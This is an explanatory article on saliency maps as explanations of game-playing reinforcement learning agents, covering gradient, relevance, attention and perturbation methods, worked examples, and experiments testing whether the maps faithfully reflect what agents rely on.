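# Saliency maps as explanations of agents that act from pixels, and why users find them confusing

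## What a saliency map of a game-playing agent shows

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most affect a trained system's output, by some stated measure. The technique comes from image classification, where an overlay can reveal whether a program labels a photograph "horse" because of the horse or something else in the picture. Researchers have since applied it to video-game screens to explain programs that learn to play from the picture alone. Such a program is a pixel-level agent, a trained system that chooses actions directly from images or other raw sensor input. It has no built-in definition of a ball or a ghost, and its inner workings are a large set of numerical weights, so a picture of what it responds to is appealing. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 32 works on saliency maps for agents. Most of the experiments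 use games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s.

Whether a saliency map helps a viewer depends on its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what drives the agent's output, and on whether the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. These are easy to confuse, but viewers can misread a faithful map, or all find a map clear when it is wrong about the agent.

### The agent and its numbers

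In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and scores for each brick the ball knocks out. An agent learns the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step it receives an observation made up only of pixels, takes an action and collects a reward, here the change in the game score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018), the agents received one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and had a memory that carried over from earlier frames. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020), the agents received the last four frames together, each 84 by 84 pixels, so the input itself contained movement.

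The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it observes into an action. A neural network typically gives each available action a score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, where z is the logit:

p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This causes a problem for one well-known kind of saliency map.

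Many agents also learn to predict reward. The value of a situation, V(s), is the agent's estimate of future reward from there. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is its estimate of future reward from taking one action there. Later rewards count for less. Greydanus and colleagues multiplied reward by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a brick that falls a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one that falls now. Some agents, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), output only Q-values and take the action with the highest. Actor-critic agents output both a policy and a value.

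When the ball in Breakout is dropping towards the left edge, the Q-value of moving left is much higher than the others, because missing the ball loses a life. While the ball is rising, the Q-values are close together, because the paddle has time to reach any position. Subtracting the state's value V from Q gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average choice.

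The differences between the Q-values of an agent's possible actions can be tiny. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the submarine game Seaquest the best action's Q-value beat the runner-up's by about 0.04 on average, while the average value of a situation was about 15. A change to the screen that shifts every Q-value by one per cent therefore moves each by about 0.15, almost four times the margin that decides the action. A saliency map drawn from raw Q-values is liable to show what makes a situation good or bad, when the viewer wanted to know why the agent chose its action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out the same ambiguity in DQN agents and say that people who apply saliency maps to them often ignore it.

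### Maps from inside the network

The oldest method measures how sensitive a network's output is to a small change in each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed it for image classifiers. A single backward pass, also used in training, gives the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and pixels with large gradients appear bright on the map. For an agent, the output can be a Q-value, a state value or an advantage. When there are several outputs, the full table of derivatives is the Jacobian, and the term "Jacobian saliency" is common in papers on agents.

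Wang and colleagues drew two such maps for Enduro, a racing game, with the size of the gradient in the red channel of the picture. The map for the value lit up on the score counter and along the road, particularly at the horizon, where new cars appear. The map for the advantage stayed mostly dark on an empty road and lit up when a car was directly in front. An agent therefore has more than one correct map for the same frame, depending on the output being explained.

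Gradient maps tend to be noisy. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a gradient describes the most effective tiny change to the pixels, which is usually a speckle that no game would draw. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, gives up detail for a smoother picture. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it works on the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient over each grid to get that grid's weight, takes the weighted sum of the grids, and keeps the positive part. The result is a soft blob, which software then stretches to the size of the screen.

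Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output among the input pixels instead of differentiating it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, define it by the condition that the scores of all the pixels must add up to the output. The map therefore accounts for the size of the output, not for how the output would respond to small changes. Huber, Weitz and colleagues describe the procedure for a DQN. It starts at the Q-value of the action being explained and works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions. Under the rule they start from, only positive contributions count. If a neuron has 10 units of relevance and its three inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the inputs receive 7.5, 2.5 and 0.

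On a crowded screen, this rule highlights nearly everything. Huber, Weitz and colleagues therefore changed it for most of the image-processing layers so that the largest contributor receives all 10 units. In Pac-Man, this shrank the highlighting to the area around the player. Both versions show the same agent, and it is partly a matter of taste which explains it better.

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) instead built the map into the agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. A vision network turns the frame into a coarse grid. Each cell holds a key, which describes what is there, and some content to pass on. A second network, which picks the actions, issues four queries at every step. For each query, the agent scores every cell by taking the inner product of the query and the cell's key, so cells with matching keys score high. A softmax over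 the cells turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and these weights form the map. The agent then uses the weights to average the cells' contents, so a cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. The network that picks the actions receives information about the current frame only through these averages.

This is a stronger guarantee than an overlay computed afterwards can give. In Breakout, the weights first spread out around the ball, then narrowed to a spot on its path, and when the ball crossed that spot, the paddle moved to meet it. Mott and colleagues call these spots trip wires. The bottleneck did not lower the agent's score, since its median over 57 games was higher than that of both comparison agents. But the method can explain only agents built with the bottleneck. Each cell also already blends information from surrounding pixels and earlier frames, so a bright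 cell is not quite the same as an important part of the screen. Mott and colleagues say that the maps do not necessarily explain a decision completely.

### Altering the picture and running the network again

Gradients and relevance propagation need access to the network's internals. The alternative is to change something on the screen and measure how much the agent's output changes. This is slower, because the network must run again for each change, but it works on any agent.

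Object saliency does this by removing a whole recognised object. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, slid small reference pictures of the game's objects across the screen to find where each one was, painted one object over with the background colour, and compared Q-values for the chosen action:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

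Iyer and colleagues use the example of Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. If moving right is worth 12 with a certain ghost on the screen and 15 without it, the ghost scores −3. A negative score marks a "bad" object and a positive score a "good" one. They compared this object map with a gradient map of the same screen and judged that the gradient map showed only a vague region, while the object map showed which objects mattered and how much. The drawback is that someone must supply the list of objects in advance.

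Perturbation saliency, in the form that Greydanus and colleagues gave it, needs no such list. It alters a small region of the image, whatever happens to be there. They chose a blur because a grey or black square brings new edges and colours into the picture, and a network may respond to those; a grey square might even raise a classifier's score for "elephant". A blur smears the ball without putting anything new in its place, so the network has vaguer information about where the ball is. In symbols, the altered frame is

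I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M is a soft round mask, strongest at the chosen point and fading over a few pixels. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Near the chosen point the result is mostly blur, and far from it the frame is untouched.

The network then runs again on the altered frame, with all the earlier frames left as they were. If z is the list of logits for the original and z′ the list for the altered version, the saliency of that point for the policy is

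S = ½ ‖z − z′‖²

that is, half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which on an 80-by-80 frame comes to 256 reruns, and then enlarged the grid of scores to the full size of the screen.

The same reruns give a second map, for the value:

S_V = ½ (V − V′)²

"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" usually colours the policy map blue and the value map red. The policy map marks pixels that affect the agent's choice of action, and the value map marks pixels that affect the score it expects. A cluster of bricks still worth points can affect the expected score a good deal without affecting whether the paddle should go left now, in which case it would show up red with no blue.

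### A worked example

In a made-up example of how the policy score behaves, a Breakout agent has three actions, left, stay and right, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. The softmax gives left a probability of about 0.67.

Suppose blurring the ball changes the logits to 1.5, 1.2 and 0.1. Subtracting these from the original logits gives 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The squares add up to 0.30, and S is half of that, 0.15. The probability of left drops from 0.67 to 0.50, which makes left about as likely as all the other actions combined.

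If blurring the score display instead raised all three logits by 1, to 3.0, 2.0 and 1.0, the squared changes would add up to 3 and S would be 1.5, ten times the value for the ball. Yet the probabilities would not change. The overlay would show a bright score display and a dim ball, although only the ball affects which way the paddle moves.

In a third, less extreme case, blurring a brick swaps the logits of the two rejected actions, giving 2.0, 0.0 and 1.0. The probability of left stays at 0.67, but S is 1.0 because the formula also counts changes in the logits of actions the agent was not going to take.

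The problem arises because the formula uses logits. If Greydanus and colleagues had used probabilities instead, the score display would have had a saliency of zero, while the brick's would have stayed above zero. They report that logits gave sharper maps, which is some reason to use them, but sharpness is a property of the picture rather than the agent. This made-up example can't show how often a real agent's logits move together like this, which would have to be measured. It does show that a brighter patch can matter less to the agent's choice than a dimmer one.

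### Keeping only what bears on the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, raised this objection to both the blur method and object saliency, using an example in which the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it from the board changes the estimated value of every move a great deal, so the earlier formulas mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal makes another move more attractive but doesn't change the value of the bishop move.

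Their remedy is SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It keeps the rerunning and replaces the score. The formula takes Q-values and has two ingredients. Call the chosen action â, the original situation s and the altered one s′. A softmax over all the Q-values gives the chosen action a relative standing P, and the first ingredient is how far that standing falls:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

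For the other ingredient, leave the chosen action out and apply a softmax to the rest, before and after the alteration. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, is zero if the rejected actions keep their relative standing and grows as they are reshuffled. SARFA turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

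S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

When the logits from the Breakout example replace the Q-values, blurring the ball gives a Δp of 0.162. The probabilities of the rejected actions hardly change relative to each other (stay's share of their total goes from 73 to 75 per cent), so K is about 0.999 and the ball's saliency is 0.28. Blurring the score display gives a Δp of zero, so its saliency is zero, and the brick's saliency is also zero.

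| What the blur covers | Logits for left, stay, right | Probability of left | Score by Greydanus and colleagues' formula | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.67 | – | – |
| The ball | 1.5, 1.2, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| The score display | 3.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A brick | 2.0, 0.0, 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0 |

The last two columns can be compared by rank but not by absolute size, and the ball moves from last to first. The scores here depend almost entirely on Δp. At a Δp of 0.16, the divergence D would have to reach about 7 to halve the score, so K lowers the score substantially only when the relative probabilities of the rejected actions change a lot. K does seem to be useful in chess, where Puri and colleagues found that Δp and K together identified the pieces human experts considered important better than either did alone.

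SARFA's narrower focus helps explain why an agent chose a particular action, such as moving left, but it leaves out part of the reason the agent expects many points from a situation. Huber, Limmer and André looked through SARFA maps of Atari agents and found none that marked the in-game score, which the other methods they tested regularly highlighted.

### What the map leaves out

The blur formula squares the changes in the logits, so the score doesn't show their direction. A blur that changes the logits in the opposite way to blurring the ball, moving them to 2.5, 0.8 and −0.1, also scores 0.15, but it raises the probability of left from 0.67 to 0.80. The map therefore shows a feature that supports the move and one that counts against it in the same shade of blue. Object saliency avoids this problem because its scores are signed. Relevance propagation can also produce signed scores, although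 the rule that Huber, Weitz and colleagues used discards negative contributions.

A saliency map also doesn't show why the agent uses a bright region. A bright ball in Breakout is equally consistent with an agent that tracks the ball to meet it and one that has memorised a sequence of moves and uses the ball's position to time them. Viewers have to infer the reason, and they can get it wrong. Mott and colleagues point out that maps made by perturbing the image cannot reveal a decision that depends on something absent from the frame. For example, Ms. Pac-Man may turn into a corridor because there is no ghost in it, and blurring the corridor doesn't change that.

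The map also misses what the agent remembers, because the blur changes only the current frame and an agent with a memory may have worked out the ball's speed from earlier ones. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure memory's influence separately by shrinking the contents of the agent's memory by one per cent and recording how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, memory mattered most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, because the policy may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

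A saliency map also does not show the future rewards that the agent learned to maximise. Saulières divides explanations of single actions into those that give the importance of features and those that give expected outcomes, such as the states or rewards an action should lead to. Saliency maps are in the first group. A highlighted patch of brick wall does not show whether the agent is aiming the ball there, how many points it predicts from doing so, or what it would have scored by going right. One frame's map also does not show how the agent would act in a different situation, which is why Huber, Weitz and colleagues paired their maps with strategy summaries, short sets of clips chosen to show how an agent behaves in informative situations.

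All of this would hold even for a perfectly faithful map, and some maps are not faithful. Greydanus and colleagues nevertheless concluded that saliency gives "significant insight into an RL agent's decisions and learning behavior". Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that reading a strategy off a few isolated frames invites "post-hoc storytelling and confirmation bias". They say a map becomes evidence only after someone has quantified it and checked the numbers against the agent's behavior.

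## What developers have learned by watching saliency videos

Greydanus and colleagues based their favourable verdict mostly on watching saliency videos. They trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders for 40 million frames each, by which point all three scored well above human players. They then made videos of three episodes, 2,000 frames each, and noted whatever stood out.

### Three agents that play well

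In Pong, two paddles bat a ball back and forth, with the opponent's paddle controlled by a simple program built into the game. The agent beat this program over 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the program could not return. Saliency maps suggested that while the agent lined up this shot, its policy depended on little besides the position of its own paddle, and hardly at all on the approaching ball. After the shot, the saliency moved to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine, which worked because the ball and this opponent always moved in the same predictable way. From ordinary video, they had supposed that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

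The agent may instead have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames, which the maps would not show because they leave out memory. This would fit the preliminary result on memory. An agent replaying a routine and an agent following the ball from memory could produce much the same map. Changing how the opponent moves would help tell them apart, but Greydanus and colleagues do not report trying this.

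Their interpretation of the Space Invaders agent is better supported. In this game, the player slides a ship along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens. They could not tell from the play alone whether the agent was spraying shots at dense clusters or picking out single targets. In the videos, the policy map marked one alien, the agent fired at it, and the value map then marked the same alien as the reward approached. The agent could have fired elsewhere, so the shot is a small check on the interpretation that it was aiming at the marked alien.

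In Breakout, strong agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected the likely tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game, but the location became salient within a single frame and stayed so until the tunnel was finished. In their example, the value map was nearly blank at first. Twenty frames later the far left of the wall lit up, and it stayed bright for another 70 frames. They describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". But the value map shows what affects the agent's forecast of its score, and that forecast might have changed only because the ball happened to open a gap there.

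They also compared copies of each agent saved every ten million training frames. The early Breakout maps were diffuse. Later, the policy map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the upper left corner of the wall. Half-trained Space Invaders agents responded mainly to the shield in front of the ship and seemed to fire without aiming. In Pong, the saliency shifted slightly towards the ball as training went on, which conflicts a little with the idea that the finished agent can play without tracking the ball.

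### Three agents that play badly

Agents trained with the same method never reached human scores on Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, so Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to look for the reason. Several Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts or to Ms. Pac-Man herself. Eating the pellets changes how a corridor looks, so the agents may have been using the corridors to track their own position. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between floating platforms, the agent responded to the goal at the top of the screen but not to the platform it had to land on. The Enduro agent responded to the distant mountains but not to the car it was about to hit.

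The missing ghosts led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero for being caught rather than a penalty. This lead is useful and took little effort to find. But any agent that has not learned to dodge ghosts will probably have dim ghosts on its saliency map, whether the cause is the reward, too little training or something else. Greydanus and colleagues do not report adding a penalty and retraining the agent, so their diagnosis remains a reasonable guess.

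Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark that would supply this missing step. They plan to break agents on purpose and give a coding program, built on a large language model, one explanation method to help it repair each agent. The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair recovers:

repair score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

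If a healthy agent earns 100 points, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 60, the repair score is 0.5. An explanation method gets credit only for raising the score above what the coding program reaches without any explanation. Saliency maps are one of the candidate methods. The benchmark is still a design without results, but Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make at least one fault harder to repair, by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

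### The planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues also ran a test in which they knew the right answer beforehand. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For one group of agents, the pixels indicated the move that an expert agent was most likely to make, with one pixel for each action. For a control group, the pixels had random values. Both groups learned by imitation, training to predict the expert's moves rather than finding good moves by trial and error. Training stopped after three million frames, when every agent was scoring at or above the human level.

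Greydanus and colleagues compared "overfit" agents, which could succeed by reading a hint in the pixels and ignoring the game, with control agents, which had to use the game itself. They could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games, and the hint pixels stood out in the overfit agents' maps. In a survey of 31 students, more people picked the control agent as the more robust one after seeing the maps than before.

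This is the study's best evidence for saliency because it leaves little room for interpretation. The two groups had the same kind of network, games and expert to imitate, but the extra pixels held useful information for only one group. The control group also guards against the possibility that the map highlights any odd mark at the edge of the screen, since it would then have highlighted the pixels in both groups. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified a map only in this case, where they had inserted the feature themselves.

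It was also an easy case, because the hint sat apart from the action, where a good player has no reason to look, and the developers knew where it was. A shortcut that an agent finds on its own may involve an object that a good player would also watch.

### A shortcut that looked like good play

Pong contains a shortcut of this kind. The built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is almost always close to the ball's height. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues measured a correlation above 0.99 between the two heights. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball might use its paddle as a second clue to the ball's position.

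Delfosse and colleagues found that saliency maps for standard pixel-level agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, the agents' scores fell to about the level of random play. The unfamiliar image alone might have lowered the scores, so they also tried a version in which the paddle stayed visible but stopped moving after it had returned the ball. They say the results from the two versions cast serious doubt on the maps' faithfulness.

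The maps did highlight the important object, the opponent's paddle, but they could not show that the agent was using it to locate the ball. A viewer who sees three sensible objects highlighted will probably assume a sensible strategy, so the mistake here may lie more in how viewers read the map than in the map itself. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, say that such maps lead viewers to assume this, and that altering the game is the only way to expose the shortcut. The second claim is slightly too strong, because Delfosse and colleagues first noticed the shortcut in the readable rules of an agent they had built from named objects, though they needed the altered games to confirm it in the pixel-level agents.

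Watching saliency videos can alert a developer to problems worth investigating, such as an agent ignoring an object it ought to use or relying on a cue that should not be there. It cannot establish that the developer's explanation of the agent's strategy is true, and developers seldom test their explanations. Beylier and colleagues cite a 2020 count in which only 7 per cent of such claims were backed by an experiment.

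### Measuring attention during training

Beylier and colleagues' own study, from November 2025, replaces the viewer's impression with a number for each object. They label the pixels that belong to the ball, the paddle, the bricks and so on in a fixed set of 50 frames. For each frame, they use layer-wise relevance propagation to find the neurons in the last hidden layer that carry 90 per cent of the output's relevance, and then trace each of those neurons back to the pixels. An object's score is

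h(object) = average over frames of Σ_k R_k × R_k(object)

where R_k is the relevance of neuron k to the output and R_k(object) is the part of that neuron's own map that falls on the object. Suppose one neuron carries 60 per cent of the relevance and half of its map falls on the ball, while another carries 30 per cent and a third of its map falls on the ball. Together they give the ball 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

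Beylier and colleagues repeat the calculation throughout training to produce what they call an attention trajectory. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the scores must come from the agent. As further safeguards, they compare agents trained under different conditions, test whether differences in attention accompany differences in behaviour, and repeat the main results with other kinds of saliency map.

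Beylier and colleagues got their clearest result in Breakout, where they trained ten agents with each of four learning methods. At first, before their scores had improved much, all the agents shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle. Later, the share of attention on the bricks rose again to about 60 per cent in agents trained with DQN or a variant called QR-DQN, but stayed near 20 per cent in those trained with the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks did no measurable harm to any of the agents.

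QR-DQN originally scored about 400 points, the same as A2C and PPO, so the scores alone would not have revealed this weakness. The attention scores suggested which agents would do worse after the recolouring, and the test could have disproved that prediction. None of the 2018 case studies of strong agents included a test like this.

In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues built a version of Pong with an extra ball that earned nothing. The agents still kept some of their attention on it. In test trials where they could reach only one of the two balls, they usually chose the one that earned points, but sometimes went for the worthless one. In another version, the extra ball earned a reward whenever it bounced off the paddle, and the agents shifted both their attention and their choices to it. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

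A third experiment is less conclusive. Agents controlled a simulated human arm and had to press one of four coloured buttons. They relied more on signals from the arm's joints and muscles than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the agents had memorised their positions. Agents trained with moving buttons did pay more attention to the buttons, but they mostly had not learned the task, scoring about −4.5 on average against 76.4 for the others, which weakens the comparison. A more direct test would be to train an agent with fixed buttons and then move them.

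The method also requires someone to choose the objects beforehand, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss relations such as distance and speed. In ordinary Pong, it could measure how much attention the agent gives the opponent's paddle, but it couldn't show that the agent is using the paddle in place of the ball.

Averaging maps over many frames also hides the order of events. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an Atari agent that sees one patch of the screen at a time and chooses where to look next. Added up over the early part of a game, the places it looked at were close to those that human players looked at, but the order was quite different. In one scene, it stared at an empty area while its own character was in the opposite part of the screen. These maps record where the agent looked rather than what affected its output, but adding up either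 kind of map hides the order.

### Recent practice

Developers still read maps in the older way. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) tracks the saliency of an agent's inputs, which are coordinates rather than pixels, through the phases of a flight. The target's coordinates become more salient near the end, which the paper takes to reflect "the agent's precision and intent". The rise shows only that the output had become more sensitive to those coordinates.

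Other papers add measurements or comparisons. *ARB4WM* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that control simulated bodies, calculates how much of the saliency falls on the target and how widely it spreads, but only for a single frame of one run. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares failed and normal runs of a robot just before events such as a grasp. In the failed runs, attention was weaker on the target object and the gripper, and stronger on the background. The researchers took this as a reason to examine the network's internal representations as well.

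*VLA-Trace* (2026) combines attention measurements with tests that replace parts of the robot's camera image with background. For a robot model called OpenVLA, hiding the robot's own body cut the success rate by about 69 points, while hiding the object it was supposed to handle cut it by about 48.

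## Experiments that test the maps against the agent

Hiding part of a robot's view is a direct way to find out what the robot relies on, but claims about game-playing agents have rarely been tested this way. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020, reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of them used maps as evidence for claims about agents, making 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated a bright area as something the agent was focusing on. Forty of them (87 per cent) also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three, the 7 per cent that Beylier and colleagues cite, came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the claims came from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about the Pong shot and the Breakout tunnel, and none of the eight came with such evidence.

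Two of the three experiments made only a simple change to the game. Saliency maps of a Ms. Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised positions, so its developers put one extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and kept to its old moves. The same developers turned a triangular formation of enemy ships in Space Invaders upside down. Their agent kept shooting from the left, as it had learned to, and failed to clear the ships.

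Other claims were too vague to test. According to one, a Seaquest agent noticed a diver, which was "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious observation could show this to be false, because nobody has said what it would mean for the agent to misunderstand a diver. They recommend a fixed form for such claims:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

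For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the salient bricks show the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. This can be tested, because an agent that can identify a tunnel should also respond to one in another part of the wall.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Checking this requires moving the tunnel, which a blur cannot do. A game keeps a record of its state, including the positions of the ball, the paddle and every remaining brick. It draws each frame from that record, and the agent's network turns the frame into scores for the actions. A blur changes the frame after the game has drawn it, so the ball's recorded position stays the same, but the network receives a picture that the game could never have produced. The agent never trained on such pictures, so its output may partly reflect how strange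 the picture is.

If a researcher changes the game's state instead, the game draws a new frame by its ordinary rules. For example, all the bricks in Breakout can be moved a few columns to the right, and the result still looks like Breakout. Atrey and colleagues made such changes with Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly.

A change of state can still be a poor test if it alters too much. Moving a tunnel sideways keeps the tunnel intact, but moving the player's character across a maze also changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" for an intervention like this, which unintentionally alters other things that matter.

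### A moved tunnel, a false score and nearby enemies

Atrey and colleagues used the actor-critic method A2C to train agents on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million steps. They then generated gradient, object and perturbation saliency maps for the same altered states.

One experiment in Breakout started from a frame whose saliency map was bright around a gap in the bricks. It shifted the wall sideways and also tried mirror images of it, with and without moving the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to recognise such gaps, the bright patch should have moved with the gap and stayed about as strong. Instead, the gap became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on where the gap was on the screen.

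This is stronger evidence against the claim about the agent than against the map. If an agent learned to exploit a gap in only one place, perhaps because it always dug there during training, a faithful map should change when the gap moves. The experiment also measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the part of the claim about behaviour remains untested.

In Amidar, the player has to travel along every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own character, although a human player could manage without it. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed number in four ways:

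- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They froze it at a number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They averaged the results over 50 samples, covering the first 1,000 steps of play.

The agent collected less reward under all four alterations, usually because it died early, and some alterations reduced the reward more than others. Yet the brightness of the score display changed in nearly the same way as in the normal game. With object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, depending on the alteration. Even at 0.274, one quantity accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Gradient maps gave similar correlations, from 0.26 to 0.29, while those for perturbation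 maps were close to zero or slightly negative.

Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four object-saliency correlations was statistically significant, but three are significant according to the figures in their appendix. This hardly affects the conclusion, because a weak correlation can easily pass a significance test when there are many time steps. Some of the correlation may also come from how they handled deaths. After an agent died, they set the saliency to zero and kept its reward at the last value, so both fell below their values in the normal game at the same time.

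The maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it harmed the agent's play. But they did not show how the agent used the score, and a viewer could not have told from the maps which of the altered games was going badly.

The last test checked the researchers' impression, from watching the Amidar maps, that enemies close to the player were brighter than distant ones, as might be expected if the agent had learned to dodge. They measured distance and object saliency over 1,000 frames and found no consistent pattern among the five enemies. One was somewhat brighter when near, with a correlation of −0.275, while another was slightly brighter when far away. When they then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away, the correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none differed reliably from zero.

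The perturbation maps support the impression more than Atrey and colleagues' summary suggests. In ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.126, and they had the most data for that enemy. Distance therefore did little to cause the faint pattern seen in ordinary play. Something that tends to vary with distance, such as an enemy's position in the maze, may account for the rest.

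### What "exploratory" means

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools. A developer can use a map to form a hypothesis, but needs other evidence before believing it. Getting that evidence does not always require a special version of the game. In the enemy test, measuring the distances was enough to cast doubt on the researchers' interpretation.

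The three tests can't show how often maps mislead people, because they cover only two games and one learning method, and the researchers chose hypotheses about behaviour that struck them as atypical, interesting or popular. The tests also don't directly refute Greydanus and colleagues, whose agents had a memory. Atrey and colleagues used agents without memory, and warn that repeated changes to the game would work poorly on agents that can remember.

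Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also points out that when a hypothesis fails, these tests cannot show whether the map misrepresented the agent or the viewer misread a good map. Misreading seems more likely in the tunnel and score tests, because nothing in the results contradicts the maps themselves. Finding out whether a map is faithful requires a test that does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

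### Scrambling the network

The simplest such test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in 2018 and called it a sanity check. The researcher randomizes the output layer and draws the map again, then repeats this for each earlier layer in turn until no learned weights remain. A map that reflects what the network learned should change considerably along the way.

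Some maps of image classifiers barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that certain methods produce coherent and plausible pictures even then. This can happen if a method mostly traces the outlines in the image, since an outline of a horse looks like a sensible explanation for the label "horse". A viewer cannot tell from the map alone that this has happened.

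Huber, Limmer and André ran the check on DQN agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, with 1,000 frames from each game. They compared five methods that alter the image and rerun the network. Two of these were the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA, which scores only what is relevant to the chosen action. The other three came from image classification. Occlusion Sensitivity slides a solid patch across the image, RISE covers many random parts of it at once, and LIME covers whole segments and fits a simple model to the results.

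Most of the methods passed, including SARFA. LIME's maps kept similar outlines after the scrambling, probably because LIME divides a given frame into the same segments every time. The blur method had a more serious problem, because its maps changed too little when the researchers scrambled the output layer, even though that layer most directly influences the agent's decision.

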